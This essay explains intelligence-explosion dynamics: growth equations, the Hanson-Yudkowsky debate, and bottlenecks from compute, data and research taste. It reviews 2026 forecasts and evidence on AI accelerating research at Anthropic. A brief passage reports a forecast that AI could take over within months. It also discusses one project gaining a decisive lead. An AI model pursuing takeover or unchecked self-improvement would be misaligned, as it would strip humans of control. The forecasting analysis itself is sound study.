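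Ord starts from a general equation, *dA*/*dt* = *f*(*A*), in which the speed of improvement depends only on current capability, *A*. Different choices of *f* give very different growth curves.

| Speed of improvement, *f*(*A*) | How *A* grows | Finite-time singularity? |
|---|---|---|
| √*A* | Like *t*², with the percentage growth rate always falling | No |
| *A* | Exponentially | No |
| *A* log *A* | Doubly exponentially | No |
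| *A*² | Like 1/(*t*\* − *t*), which goes to infinity at time *t*\* | Yes |

Economists usually assume that *f* is a power of *A*, in which case every curve that grows faster than exponentially has a finite-time singularity. If the equation for the accelerating case held forever, infinitely many doublings would take about 7.7 years in total.

Under the equation *dA*/*dt* = *A* log *A*, the logarithm of *A* grows exponentially. If the logarithm doubles every year, a system that starts at 10 reaches 100 after one year, 10,000 after two, 100 million after three and 10<sup>16</sup> after four. *A* eventually overtakes any exponential but is still finite on every date.

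To find out whether a curve has a singularity, one can add up the time that each small gain takes. A gain of *dA* takes *dA*/*f*(*A*), so the time needed to reach infinity is

*t*\* = ∫ *dA*/*f*(*A*)

from the starting level to infinity. The total is finite for *A*² and infinite for *A* log *A*. The zone between exponential growth and a singularity is narrow, since even *A*(log *A*)² gives a finite total.

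Ord thinks growth could fall in that zone if the two factors have different sources. For example, *A* might be the number of AI researchers, with each one's contribution rising as the logarithm of that number because they learn a little from one another. Ray Kurzweil suggested the same equation in 2003. He thought doubly exponential growth was already visible in long-run data, and doubted that a finite world could produce infinite knowledge. Ord acknowledges that duplicated effort or scarcer ideas could easily push growth out of the zone.

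### Solomonoff's four years

Ray Solomonoff's 1985 model shows how a singularity can come from shorter and shorter generations. Computing speeds had been doubling at a steady rate, a version of Moore's law. Solomonoff asked what would happen if AI systems did the research that kept the doublings coming. Suppose the first doubling takes two years. The AI researchers then run on chips that are twice as fast, so they finish the next doubling in one year and the one after that in six months:

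2 + 1 + ½ + ¼ + … = 4 years

At the end of the fourth year, the model has infinite computing speed and an infinite supply of AI labour.

The roboticist Hans Moravec later found that the speed-up doesn't have to be exponential to produce a singularity. If the *n*th generation of machines is *n*² times as fast as the first, the generations take 2 years, 6 months, about 2.7 months and so on, for a total of about 3.3 years. If it is only *n* times as fast, they take 2 years, 1 year, 8 months, 6 months and so on. That total grows without limit, so there is no singularity.

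Both calculations assume that each generation needs the same amount of work, but sustaining Moore's law has taken more and more researchers and capital. Switching a chip factory to a new process also takes time, however fast its designers think.

### Ord's theorem

AI development proceeds in steps, because a system has to exist before it can help to build the next one. Ord therefore replaces the smooth equation with a sequence. *A*<sub>n</sub> is the capability after *n* trips round the loop, Δ*A*<sub>n</sub> is the gain from one trip, and *T*<sub>n</sub> is the time the *n*th trip takes. He proves that *A* has a finite-time singularity if and only if two conditions hold:

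1. The generation times *T*<sub>1</sub> + *T*<sub>2</sub> + *T*<sub>3</sub> + … add up to a finite number.
2. The gains Δ*A*<sub>1</sub> + Δ*A*<sub>2</sub> + Δ*A*<sub>3</sub> + … add up to more than any bound.

The proof has three cases. If only finitely many generations occur before a given date, *A* is still finite on that date, because each gain is finite. If infinitely many occur but their total gain is bounded, *A* is bounded too. If infinitely many occur and their total gain is unbounded, *A* passes every finite level by that date.

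Meeting one condition cannot make up for failing the other. If the generations take 1, ½, ⅓, ¼ and so on, the times add up to infinity, so there is no singularity, however large the gains. If the *n*th generation instead takes 1/*n*<sup>1.01</sup>, which is only slightly less, the total time is finite. Gains as small as 1, ½, ⅓, ¼ and so on are then enough for a singularity.

With a fixed generation time, the first condition always fails. For example, if each generation lasts a year and adds the square of the current capability, a capability of 1 grows to 2, 6, 42, 1,806 and 3,263,442 over five years. The continuous version of the same rule, *dA*/*dt* = *A*², reaches infinity after one year.

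Over those five years, the average doubling time within each generation falls from 12 months to just over one month, although every generation still takes a year. Someone who tracked only doubling times could easily mistake this for an approaching singularity. Rising growth rates are also an unreliable sign. If capability kept growing in a pattern of 10 per cent one month, 20 per cent the next and 30 per cent the month after, it would grow faster than exponentially but never reach infinity. Ord suggests that governments might require leading laboratories to report their generation times.

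### What a floor on generation time does

Suppose the first generation takes 12 months and each later one takes half as long as the one before. The table compares this with a case in which no generation can take less than three months.

| Generation | Length with no floor (months) | Finished by month | Length with a floor (months) | Finished by month |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 12 | 12 | 12 | 12 |
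| 2 | 6 | 18 | 6 | 18 |
| 3 | 3 | 21 | 3 | 21 |
| 4 | 1.5 | 22.5 | 3 | 24 |
| 5 | 0.75 | 23.25 | 3 | 27 |
| 10 | 0.02 | 23.98 | 3 | 42 |

With a floor on how long each generation takes, only four generations finish within 24 months, instead of all of them. If each generation doubles capability, the system is by then 16 times as capable as at the start. Its capability grows 16-fold every year after that, which is very fast exponential growth but not a singularity.

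Ord thinks progress could plausibly begin as an exponential at human speed, then grow faster than exponentially while automation shortens each generation. It would then settle into a new exponential at machine speed and finally level off. He also points out that progress could be dangerously fast even if the shape of the curve didn't change. For example, a tenfold speed-up would bring a decade of progress every year.

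The minimum time an improvement takes depends on what the AI is improving. Rewriting a scaffold, the software around a model, is quick, but the gains soon run out without a new model. At the other extreme, developing a successor to the most advanced method of printing circuits on chips might take decades.

The training run is the main delay in producing a new model. It can take three months or more, according to *What if automating AI R&D triggers an intelligence explosion?* (Chan, Winter and colleagues, 2026). The paper's 22 authors include the deep-learning pioneers Geoffrey Hinton and Yoshua Bengio, OpenAI's Jakub Pachocki and Anthropic's Jack Clark. They write that a developer could shorten the wait by continuing to improve the same model after its main training, or by finding methods that reach a given capability with less training. They don't know how far either approach could go.

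The three-month length of a training run is partly a choice, though. A developer can stop a run earlier and accept a weaker model, and would have more reason to do so if better methods were arriving every week. Tests of new methods are harder to shorten, because a small, quick experiment may not show what works at full scale. Chan and colleagues focus on intelligence explosions driven by software alone, because hardware takes years to make and install.

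### One system racing ahead, or a whole economy

A fast process could put one project far ahead of all the others, or many projects could advance together. Robin Hanson and Eliezer Yudkowsky debated this on their blogs in late 2008, and *The Hanson-Yudkowsky AI-Foom Debate* (Hanson and Yudkowsky, 2013) collects the exchange. "Foom" is their word for an AI improving itself very quickly.

Hanson imagined a company called UberTool that uses its tools to improve its tools, keeps the results secret, and plans to emerge with costs so low that it can dominate most industries. He asked what would persuade an investor that the plan had even a tiny chance. He argued that tools have always helped people make better tools, but that these bursts of mutual improvement usually run out quickly. At most three in history, he said, had substantially changed the growth rate of the world economy.

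Hanson's test case was Douglas Engelbart, who saw in 1962 that computers could help people build better computer tools. By 1968 Engelbart's team could demonstrate the mouse, hypertext and video conferencing. If a small group could ever get far ahead by improving its own tools, his should have had a good chance. Yet the team did not become radically productive, even at improving those tools, and it lost most of its funding in the early 1970s. Hanson concluded that effective tools need thousands of small insights, which usually come from a large community of builders and users. He asked why a small team of AI minds should be different.

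Yudkowsky replied that the difference is "recursivity", the speed at which a competitor's output becomes an input to its own further work. He thought this explained why human brains took over the world and Engelbart did not. A better mouse makes an engineer slightly quicker without improving the engineer's brain, but a better AI does the next round of research itself. He added that AI projects with different values would be less willing to share discoveries than Engelbart was to share the mouse with fellow scientists.

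They agreed on much of what determines the size of a winner's lead. The lead grows when early wins bring more resources or when quality depends on a few crucial choices, and it shrinks when competitors depend on one another's products or can see what the others are doing. Hanson thought farming and industry had spread more evenly than earlier innovations mainly because information leaked.

The evidence from 2026 is mixed. Information still leaks. Chan and colleagues cite an estimate that open models, which anyone can download, are about four months behind the best closed ones. But the leading companies try to stop the leaks. When METR studied Anthropic's research, Anthropic removed most of the evidence METR had found most informative. According to METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026), Anthropic said it was removing confidential information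 that could help other AI developers move faster.

A four-month lead also matters more when progress is faster. At ten times today's pace, it would equal more than three years of progress at the current rate. Even if Hanson's leaks kept rivals only a few months behind, those rivals might still be hopelessly outclassed.

How concentrated power becomes may also depend on which feedback loop runs first. Forethought's paper on three types of intelligence explosion argues that a software explosion would probably concentrate power in one company or country. An explosion that also needed better chips and more factories would involve many industries in many countries, which is closer to what Hanson expected.

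### How many years of progress could fit into one?

In Forethought's 2025 paper on how quick and big a software intelligence explosion would be, Tom Davidson and Tom Houlden guess that there is about a 60 per cent chance it would compress more than three years of AI progress into less than one year, and about a 20 per cent chance it would compress more than ten years into that time. They reached these figures by running a model many times with different values for the uncertain inputs.

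One of those inputs is how far software can improve before it reaches its limits. Davidson estimated this by interviewing people about possible gains and asking others to review the results. In a later discussion of the paper, he accepted that the true uncertainty is much wider than the range in the model. A wider range would make very large explosions more likely than the paper implies.

Chan and colleagues define an intelligence explosion in similar terms, as AI compressing years of advances into months or less. They calculate how soon progress could reach ten times its present pace once AI does all the research:

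1. They use λ = 1.40 and β = 1.01, averages of the central estimates that Ho and Whitfill (2025) made for three areas of AI research.
2. Each doubling of software quality then takes about 76 per cent as long as the last.
3. The first doubling takes 4.5 months.
4. Progress becomes ten times as fast after eight or nine doublings, which take about 17 months. A year's progress at today's pace would then take about five weeks.

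The weak point is the value assumed for λ, which duplicated effort would normally keep below 1. If λ is 0.6 and λ/β stays the same, each doubling takes about 89 per cent as long as the last, and reaching the tenfold pace takes about three years instead of 17 months. Progress would still accelerate, but people would have about twice as long to respond.

The process might also not accelerate at all, because the range of plausible values for λ/β includes values below 1 in two of the three research areas. The calculation also leaves out any shortage of compute or data. Chan and colleagues note that the ratio must eventually fall below 1 as AI approaches physical limits.

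### Forecasts made in 2026

Chan and colleagues report some tentative extrapolations in which AI automates months-long research projects by mid-2028. These extend the trend in METR's time horizon, which measures the length of tasks AI systems can complete by how long the tasks take a human expert. The time horizon had been doubling about every three months since 2024, compared with about every seven months before.

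Ord cautions that an infinite time horizon would only mean that a system could do the kinds of task in METR's test with perfect reliability. The system might still be poor at learning from a few examples or at having original ideas. A time horizon could therefore become infinite on a definite date without an intelligence explosion.

The AI Futures Project, a small forecasting group, has revised its predicted dates several times. In its April 2025 scenario, *AI 2027*, AI passes the human level in mid-2027 and reaches superintelligence by early 2028, according to Astral Codex Ten's *Introducing AI 2027*. In December 2025, the group's *AI Futures Model* put the full automation of coding about three to five years later than its previous model had.

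The dates then moved earlier again. In April 2026, the AI Futures Project's *Q1 2026 Timelines Update* moved Daniel Kokotajlo's median date for an "Automated Coder" from late 2029 to mid-2028. This milestone is reached when an AI company would rather lay off all its human software engineers than stop using AI for software engineering. In August, *Q2.5 2026 Timelines Update* (Lifland, Kokotajlo and Halstead, 2026) shortened the group's forecasts slightly.

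*Q3.5 Timelines Update* (Lifland, Halstead and colleagues, 2026) forecasts two milestones, assuming that nobody deliberately slows development by much. The largest revision followed METR's November report that Anthropic's pace of progress had roughly doubled.

- A **Superhuman AI Researcher** will probably arrive in 2027. A company would rather have this system and no human researchers than the best human researchers and no AI. In August, Kokotajlo, the most bullish of the group, had put the chance of this happening before 2029 at 50 per cent.
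- A **Top-Expert-Dominating AI**, which is better than the top human experts at virtually all tasks, has a 35 to 65 per cent chance of arriving before 2028.

They used several methods to date the first milestone.

| Method | Forecast date |
|---|---|
| Extend the recent trend in AI's research taste, its skill at choosing what to try | July or September 2027 |
| Extend the uplift that staff report | Mid-2028 |
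| Extend Anthropic's figures on how much research AI automates | Late 2027 |
| Extend the growth in uplift per ECI point | July or December 2027 |
| Run the group's full model, keeping only runs that match the present speed-up | February 2027 |

These methods share much of their evidence, which comes largely from one company, so their agreement is weaker support than it would be if they were independent. The last method also depends on rare runs of its model. Lifland and colleagues take METR's report to mean that AI has made progress 1.7 times as fast, and even Kokotajlo's version of the model had given less than a 4 per cent chance of a speed-up that large by November. Keeping only the runs that match it makes sense if the model's structure is right and only its inputs were wrong, but the group has not yet worked out whether that is the case. When they also required the runs to match a speed-up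 of 1.2 in May, the forecast moved later.

Others revised their views too. The newsletter writer Zvi Mowshowitz, in *Quickly, There's No Time* (2026), thinks the dates moved in the right direction but worries that some people are overreacting. He puts the chance of a Superhuman AI Researcher in 2027 at somewhat under 50 per cent. He also reports that the AI safety researcher Paul Christiano now expects very rapid progress very soon and thinks AI could take over within 6 to 12 months. In an earlier post, Mowshowitz quotes Benjamin Todd's extrapolation of Anthropic's data, in which Claude leads the company's research by mid-2027 and research is plausibly almost fully automated by the end of that year.

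The AI Futures Project uses its forecast to argue for an industry-wide pause. If companies agreed to pause, the events of 2027 might not show whether the forecast was right.

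## What could hold the process back

Even a very capable AI might speed up only part of AI research. Suppose 80 per cent of a laboratory's research becomes ten times faster and the other 20 per cent takes as long as before. A project that used to take 100 days now takes 8 + 20 = 28 days, so research is about 3.6 times as fast. Even if the 80 per cent took no time at all, the project would still take 20 days, so research could never be more than 5 times as fast. This is Amdahl's law again, with research tasks in place of processors. The slow 20 per cent is a bottleneck, an input that limits the whole process however plentiful the other inputs become.

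### How firm is the ceiling?

The limit on how much AI can speed up research rises as AI takes over more of the work. If AI makes 90 per cent of the work ten times faster, research as a whole becomes 5.3 times as fast, and it can't exceed 10 times however fast AI gets at its share. If AI makes 99 per cent of the work ten times faster, research becomes 9.2 times as fast, and the limit is 100 times. If AI speeds up everything, this particular limit disappears.

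Researchers can also reorganise their work. The calculation assumes that every project needs the same mix of tasks as before, but a laboratory where programming costs almost nothing could build five versions of an idea instead of debating which one to build. Economists measure this flexibility by the elasticity of substitution, σ. If σ is 0, the mix is fixed, as a bicycle needs two wheels for every frame. If σ is between 0 and 1, more of one input partly makes up for a shortage of another, but the scarce input still limits total output. If σ is 1 or more, output can grow without limit even if the scarce input does not increase.

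Tadepalli (2026), in *Efficiency vs Capability in the Intelligence Explosion*, works out the ceiling when AI can do a share α of research tasks and people must do the rest:

maximum speed-up = 1 / (1 − α)<sup>1/(1−σ)</sup>

With α at 0.8 and σ at 0, this gives 5 times, as before. With σ at 0.61, a value he takes from an Epoch AI model of automation, it gives about 62 times. Getting close to that takes very large amounts of AI labour. In his model, AI labour equal to 10 times the human staff makes research about 10 times as fast, and 100 times the staff makes it about 33 times as fast.

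Tadepalli then asks whether progress could keep accelerating if people always had to do some of the work. It could if their share shrank fast enough and AI became efficient enough at its own tasks. He estimates how fast the human share shrinks from METR's time horizon, and finds that each doubling of the horizon removes about 60 per cent of the work that still needs people. On his scale, where a score above 1 meets the condition, the shrinking human share scores 3.45 and the efficiency of AI labour only 1.07. Both conditions held in 49 per cent of his simulations, but he says this is not the probability of an explosion.

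So the tasks left to people may slow progress less than the simple arithmetic suggests. But this estimate assumes an AI can do every task shorter than its time horizon and none that are longer, and it uses 96 of METR's test tasks to represent AI research. A five-minute decision about what to study next could be harder to automate than a week of programming. Tadepalli's model also leaves out the compute needed for experiments, which could limit progress even if AI did all the thinking.

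### Growth spurts

Progress can also accelerate for a while and then stall. Cunningham and colleagues show this with a system that depends on two processes, each of which uses some compute. If *A*<sub>1</sub> and *A*<sub>2</sub> are the efficiencies of the two processes, their compute costs are 1/*A*<sub>1</sub> and 1/*A*<sub>2</sub>. The costs add up, so overall efficiency *A* is given by

1/*A* = 1/*A*<sub>1</sub> + 1/*A*<sub>2</sub>

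Suppose that AI can improve only the second process. The elasticity of *A* with respect to *A*<sub>2</sub> is then

(1/*A*<sub>2</sub>) / (1/*A*<sub>1</sub> + 1/*A*<sub>2</sub>) = *A*<sub>1</sub> / (*A*<sub>1</sub> + *A*<sub>2</sub>)

This is the second process's share of the total cost. As AI improves that process, the share shrinks and further improvements matter less. The table starts with both efficiencies at 2.

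| *A*<sub>2</sub> improves by a factor of | Overall efficiency | Effect of a further 1 per cent gain in *A*<sub>2</sub> |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1.00 | 0.50 per cent |
| 10 | 1.82 | 0.09 per cent |
| 100 | 1.98 | 0.01 per cent |

Overall efficiency cannot reach 2 unless someone improves the first process. The core feedback loop depends on this elasticity, so the loop weakens as the elasticity falls. A laboratory could therefore see self-sustaining acceleration for a few months and then lose it. The same happens when a process is close to its own limit. For example, a routine that already uses half of a chip's capacity can become at most twice as fast.

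Cunningham and colleagues expect AI to help most with work whose results are easy to check, such as making a finished model run faster, and less with designing new networks. They also distinguish narrow capabilities, meaning skill at improving algorithms, from the broad capabilities that matter outside the laboratory. Progress in narrow capabilities could accelerate without progress in broad ones accelerating too.

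### Experimental compute

An AI that has a thousand ideas a day still needs chips to test them. Machine learning researchers often can't predict what will work, so they have to run experiments, and the number needed per discovery may grow as the easy discoveries run out. Experiments already use most of the computing budget. Cunningham and colleagues cite an Epoch AI estimate that OpenAI used only 10 per cent of its research and development compute in 2024 on final training runs.

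Forethought's *Will Compute Bottlenecks Prevent a Software Intelligence Explosion?* (2025) quantifies this objection, then argues against it. The parameter σ measures how easily research labour can replace compute. The table shows how much faster progress could become with unlimited AI labour and a fixed supply of chips, if compute and labour start with equal weight.

| σ | Maximum speed-up |
|---|---|
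| 0.50 | 2 times |
| 0.71 | 6 times |
| 0.83 | 32 times |
| 0.87 | 102 times |
| 1 | No ceiling |

Epoch AI pointed to an estimate of 0.7 for American manufacturing, which implies a ceiling of about 6. Tom Davidson, who wrote the Forethought analysis, finds any ceiling below 10 implausible. Trillions of superintelligent researchers could design better experiments, run smaller ones, stop failures early and optimise every piece of software, whereas a washing-machine factory has few comparable ways to save. More efficient algorithms also let a laboratory run more experiments on the same chips.

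A sceptic can reply that only experiments close to the size of the largest models matter. Davidson answers that the largest training runs grew faster than the supply of chips over the past ten years, so the world could run fewer and fewer of these experiments, yet algorithms kept improving. This is good evidence against a hard limit, although the number of researchers also grew quickly in those years, which may have hidden the effect of a weaker limit.

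The ceilings also depend heavily on the choice of equal weights. With σ at 0.71, lowering compute's weight from 0.5 to 0.3 raises the ceiling from 6 to about 20, and raising it to 0.7 lowers the ceiling to about 2.4. Davidson gives a 10 to 40 per cent chance that, despite compute bottlenecks, better software could within a year have the same effect as a 100,000-fold increase in training compute.

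### Whitfill and Wu's two answers

Whitfill and Wu (2025), in *Will Compute Bottlenecks Prevent an Intelligence Explosion?*, tried to measure σ at AI companies instead of using estimates from factories. If σ is above 1, software progress accelerates with a fixed supply of chips whenever λ is larger than β. If σ is below 1, acceleration requires a negative β, meaning that ideas get easier to find. If σ is exactly 1, λ is multiplied by labour's weight. In the accelerating example above, with λ at 0.6 and β at 0.4, giving labour half the weight reduces 0.6 to 0.3, which is less than β, so progress slows down.

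Whitfill and Wu collected staff numbers, wages, the rental price of chips and the compute used for training at OpenAI, DeepMind, Anthropic and DeepSeek between 2014 and 2024. This gave them 27 observations, each for one company in one year. They then estimated how much a company's compute per employee rises when labour becomes 1 per cent more expensive relative to compute. If it rises by more than 1 per cent, companies are readily replacing labour with compute, and σ is above 1.

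They got two opposite results.

- **Counting raw compute**, σ is 2.58. Chips became much cheaper relative to staff, and companies bought so many more that compute and labour look like good substitutes.
- **Counting experiments near the size of the largest models**, σ is −0.10, which is statistically indistinguishable from 0. The largest models grew so quickly that each such experiment became more expensive relative to staff. Companies did not replace these experiments with researchers, which suggests that they need both.

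The data aren't good enough to show which measure is right. Whitfill and Wu had no direct figures for research compute, so they assumed it was one third of training compute at every company in every year. Epoch AI's estimate for OpenAI implies research compute was nine times training compute. Using the wrong ratio wouldn't affect the results if the true ratio had stayed constant, but a changing ratio could distort both results. The assumption also fixes the number of large experiments a company can run, which they needed to observe.

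The higher estimate also depends on how compute prices are calculated. When the researchers used another method, it fell from 2.58 to 0.89, below the dividing line, even though they describe all their checks as giving similar results. The data come from companies that employed people, and a million copies of an AI might substitute for compute in ways that a few hundred extra employees could not.

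### Training compute and data

New algorithms tend to help large training runs most, and this effect may be very strong. Tadepalli reports that Hans Gundlach and colleagues analyzed a 6,930-fold gain in algorithmic efficiency between 2012 and 2023. They attributed a factor of about 2,700 to changes that help more at larger scale, and a factor of only about 2.6 to changes whose benefit doesn't depend on scale. If future gains are similar, an AI with a fixed amount of training compute could soon run out of improvements it can use.

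Another possible explanation, according to Cunningham and colleagues, is that researchers found methods suited to large training runs because companies kept paying for larger ones. If compute stopped growing, researchers would have more reason to look for methods that work well in small runs, as university laboratories already do. Nobody has tested how much progress this could produce.

Data could limit progress because a model can't learn what its training material doesn't contain. The researcher Beren Millidge argues that most algorithmic progress is really progress in data. Some of those gains, such as those from filtering out bad text, can only be made once. But AI can help write practice problems and build simulated environments for reinforcement learning, so the supply of data may grow as AI improves. This works best where a computer can check the answers.

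### Human judgement about what to try

Easily generated ideas are useful only to a laboratory with the research taste to pick out the good ones. This skill may be hard to train because the result of a choice can take months to appear, and the most valuable ideas are rare and often look unpromising at first.

Some evidence suggests that AI is catching up. Cunningham and colleagues report that Anthropic compared Claude's decisions in AI research with those of human researchers. Claude Mythos Preview did better than the humans 64 per cent of the time in April 2026, compared with 50 per cent for Claude models released in 2025. However, Anthropic was measuring its own product, and doing well on single decisions doesn't show that a model could choose a direction for years of work.

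Forethought mentions a survey in which eight AI researchers guessed how much faster progress would be if everyone in a laboratory were as good as its best employee instead of its median one. Their median answer was six times. If that is roughly right, good judgement speeds up research a great deal even without more chips. Lacking it would hold AI back considerably, but an AI that had it could get around part of the compute bottleneck.

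### Chips, power and money

An explosion driven only by software could run on existing chips, but a slower one would need many more. Each year, the stock of AI chips has more than tripled and the compute used to train notable models has grown four- to fivefold. These rates can't continue for long without extraordinary economic growth. Spending that started at $100 billion a year and tripled annually would exceed the world economy's present annual output within seven years.

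Electricity supply and local politics may hold the process back sooner. Cunningham and colleagues cite *The Economist*'s count of at least 20 American data-centre projects cancelled in the first three months of 2026 because of local opposition. They also point out that AI companies depend largely on outside investment. If regulators or safety problems delayed new models, revenue would grow more slowly, and investors might not pay for the next round of chips.

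However, the financial feedback described earlier could fund more chips, and investors can provide money in advance if they expect large profits. Money is therefore a weaker limit while investors remain confident, but a sudden loss of confidence could stop construction long before the technology reached its own limits.

### Sandberg's seven factors

Researchers worried about most of these limits well before large language models existed. The list that Loosemore and Goertzel answered in their chapter came from Anders Sandberg, who researched the long-term future of technology at Oxford.

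| Sandberg's limiting factor | Loosemore and Goertzel's answer |
|---|---|
| Economic growth rate | AGI would change the economy so much that the earlier growth rate would hardly matter. |
| Availability of investment | Companies and governments would compete to pay for a working AGI. |
| Slow experiments | Some can't be hurried, but cleverer researchers may find ways around others. |
| Software complexity | An AGI as able as its designers could understand its design, or else move to faster hardware. |
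| Hardware requirements | A need for supercomputers would slow the early stages, until costs fell. |
| Bandwidth | AGIs could divide up the work, and a single AGI could gain a lot of speed before its internal connections limited it. |
| Delays from the speed of light | Signals in the brain are so slow that electronics leaves plenty of room. |

The answer on investment has held up very well, since companies began spending enormous sums before anyone had built an AGI. The answer on hardware also looks good, because leading models do need vast data centres and the cost of running a model of a given ability has fallen quickly.

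Loosemore and Goertzel reached the right answer on software complexity for the wrong reason, because developers turned out not to need a full understanding of a model to improve it. The experiments they considered were mostly in physical laboratories, where a crystal takes time to grow. Such delays still matter for chipmaking and clinical trials, but the experiments that now hold up AI research run on computers.

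Bandwidth has turned out to matter more than they suggested, though they did warn that an AGI's working memory might be hard to enlarge if every item in it had to connect to every other. The standard attention method in language models has this property, so doubling the length of the text roughly quadruples the computation. Engineers have found many ways to reduce this computation, but they still spend much of their effort on moving data between chips.

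### Limits from physics and mathematics

Some limits will hold whatever anyone invents. The computer scientist Roman Yampolskiy (2015) reviewed them in a paper on self-improving software. Physics limits how fast matter can compute and how quickly signals can travel, and it sets a minimum for the energy computing needs. A few calculations show how far these limits are from the human level.

- **Speed.** The physicist Seth Lloyd calculated that one kilogram of matter can perform at most about 5 × 10<sup>50</sup> operations a second. That is more than 10<sup>25</sup> times the highest estimate that Sotala cites for running a copy of a human mind. Nobody knows how to build anything close to it.
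- **Energy.** Erasing one bit of information at room temperature takes at least about 3 × 10<sup>−21</sup> joules. An Nvidia H100 chip uses about 7 × 10<sup>−13</sup> joules for each basic operation, or over 200 million times as much. The real margin is smaller, because one operation erases many bits.
- **Signal delay.** A fast nerve signal crosses the brain in about 1.5 milliseconds. A machine that thought a thousand times faster could be 450 metres across and still have the same delay relative to its speed of thought. At a million times faster, it would have to fit within 45 centimetres.

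Mathematics sets another limit. For some problems, such as finding the shortest route through a set of cities, the best known methods take about twice as long in the worst case for each city added. A computer a thousand times faster could therefore handle only about ten more cities. This counts against the idea that a superintelligence could solve any problem by thinking faster. But actual problems are often easier than the worst case, and people have found the exact shortest route through one set of 85,900 points. A machine could also be far better than people at such problems even if it found only good approximate answers.

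Rice's theorem applies more directly to self-improvement. It implies that no program can correctly decide, for every other program, whether that program will behave in some specified way. A self-improving system therefore can't have a perfect test for all possible successors, but it can limit itself to successors it can check.

A program that rewrites itself without outside data or random choices can also gain very little information. Anyone can recreate its *n*th version from the first version and the number *n*, so the later version contains at most about log<sub>2</sub> *n* extra bits of information, or 30 bits after a billion rewrites. This limit has little bearing on ability, however. AlphaGo Zero, for example, reached superhuman play from little more than the rules of Go.

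These limits are all far above the human level. They rule out infinite growth, but a shortage of chips, experiments or data could stop an intelligence explosion much earlier.

### What AI researchers expect

For *AI Researchers' Perspectives on Automating AI R&D and Intelligence Explosions*, Field, Douglas and Krueger (2026) invited 182 researchers to be interviewed and asked the 25 who agreed which limits they thought mattered. The interviews took place in August and September 2025. Seven of the 25 worked at leading AI companies, four had done so before, nine were academics, and the rest came from other companies and nonprofit organisations.

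Seventeen of the interviewed researchers described a similar path, in which AI first becomes very good at programming, then takes over parts of research, and finally runs whole projects. Only two clearly dismissed the idea that AI could recursively improve itself. But 16 of the interviews included technical doubts about explosive growth, so it appears that many of the researchers accepted recursive self-improvement without being convinced that it would lead to an explosion.

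The researchers named compute most often as a limit, in 11 interviews, and data in five. Fifteen researchers distinguished between having research ideas and carrying them out, and often expected having the ideas to be harder for AI. Two of them thought the real difficulty was telling good ideas from bad ones. One researcher at a leading company said that a model has to be able to judge its own answers before it can improve without people, and that models had only recently begun to do this.

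The compute shortage also affected whom the interviewees expected to benefit. Of the 20 who gave a clear view on whether companies would release AI that could do AI research, half expected companies to keep it for themselves. Ten interviews included the argument that chips can't serve customers and run research at the same time. The need for revenue, which favours releasing the models, also came up in ten.

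In interviews with Field and colleagues, researchers at the leading companies mostly saw a clear path to automated AI research, while academics more often saw major obstacles. The company researchers said they had seen earlier objections fail first-hand. Sceptics replied that companies have good reason to exaggerate because they need to please investors. Both explanations are plausible, and the study is too small to distinguish between them. Its participants were not chosen at random, and many were found through papers and workshops on self-improving AI, so the counts do not represent AI researchers as a whole. The interviews also took place before the models of 2026, which gave both groups much new evidence.

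## How much AI now speeds up AI research

AI companies can count how much code AI writes, ask their staff how much time it saves, and measure how quickly each new model improves on the last. These measures give widely different results. In October 2026, Anthropic's staff said that AI made them about 12 times as productive, but METR estimated that the company was improving its models only about twice as fast as before. METR's estimate is the best available, because Anthropic gave METR's researchers eleven weeks of access to internal data. However, it is hard to check, because Anthropic removed most of the key evidence from the published version.

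### More code is not more progress

Anthropic's *When AI builds itself* reports an eightfold rise in lines of code per engineer per day by the second quarter of 2026. The company says this almost certainly overstates the true productivity gain, because counting lines measures quantity rather than quality.

Even if the new code were as good as the old, eight times as much would probably not bring eight times the progress, because researchers try their most promising ideas first. Suppose a team could once test one idea a week and can now test eight. If the second-best idea is worth half as much as the best, the third-best a third as much, and so on, all eight together are worth only 2.7 times as much as the best one. Something like this seems to have happened at Anthropic. Brinsa (2026), in *Twice as Fast, Mostly Redacted*, reports that one researcher there told METR that people used to skip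 some experiments because each idea took a day or two to implement, but that they try far more ideas with AI assistance.

### Why people misjudge their own speed

People often misjudge how much AI helps them. METR tested this in 2025 with 16 experienced developers, in a trial described in IBM's *本当にAIでコーディングが速くなりますか？* ("Does AI really make coding faster?"). The developers listed real tasks from large open-source projects they had worked on for years, and METR randomly chose which tasks they could use AI on. When AI was allowed, most developers used the code editor Cursor Pro with Claude 3.5 or 3.7 Sonnet.

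Tasks took 19 per cent longer with AI. The developers had expected AI to speed them up by 24 per cent, and afterwards they still believed it had sped them up by 20 per cent. They therefore overestimated AI's effect on their speed by a factor of roughly 1.4 to 1.5. If staff at an AI company made the same error, a reported twofold speedup would really be about 1.3-fold or 1.4-fold.

The trial used much weaker models than those of 2026, so it isn't good evidence about how much AI helps now. The size of people's error in judging the effect may also have changed. But the trial shows that people who have just finished the work can be wrong even about whether AI sped them up or slowed them down.

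Anthropic's staff have reported increasingly large gains. *Wunan's Shortform* discusses earlier model documentation in which heavy users reported a median uplift of 2 times and a mean of more than 3 times. Wunan did not believe these figures, partly because of METR's trial. Staff later reported a 12-fold gain in informal Slack polls, where they voted with emoji reactions. According to The Indian Express' *How is Anthropic using AI to speed up its own development?*, this was double what they had reported a few months earlier for Claude Mythos 5.

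A few enthusiastic answers can pull up an average like this. If eight people answer 5 and two answer 40, the average is 12. The rise between polls may be more informative than the averages themselves, but only if people exaggerated by about the same amount each time, so that some of the exaggeration should cancel out. METR treated the polls as very weak evidence.

METR (2026) had already objected to Anthropic's use of a staff survey. In May 2026, it reviewed the section on automated research in the company's February report on the risks of its models, and found that the report did not adequately support its conclusion. It thought the survey provided little evidence about overall risk because of the sample size, the framing and the way the questions divided up the possible answers. It also criticised Anthropic for overlooking the possibility that AI could speed up research substantially before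 fully automating it. METR's *Updated Review of "Risks from automated R&D" section* notes that the company's case relied heavily on evidence the public could not see, including internal research tests and monitoring for signs of acceleration.

### What the laboratories count

Anthropic also tracks how much of its research AI does. It rates each kind of work on a scale from AL0, no AI involvement, to AL5, full autonomy. At AL4, which Anthropic calls "leads", AI can complete most of a task from a high-level prompt while people oversee it. Business Today's *Anthropic says Claude now leads 26% of its AI R&D work* reports that Claude led 26 per cent of the measured work in August 2026, up from less than 1 per cent in February. AI at least collaborated on more than 90 per cent of the work, but no area had reached AL5.

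This R&D Automation Index measures shares of work, so it does not directly show how much faster the research goes. If Claude did its 26 per cent instantly and everything else took as long as before, research would be about 1.35 times as fast (1/0.74). Any larger speed-up would have to come mostly from work that people and Claude do together, and the index doesn't measure how much time that saves.

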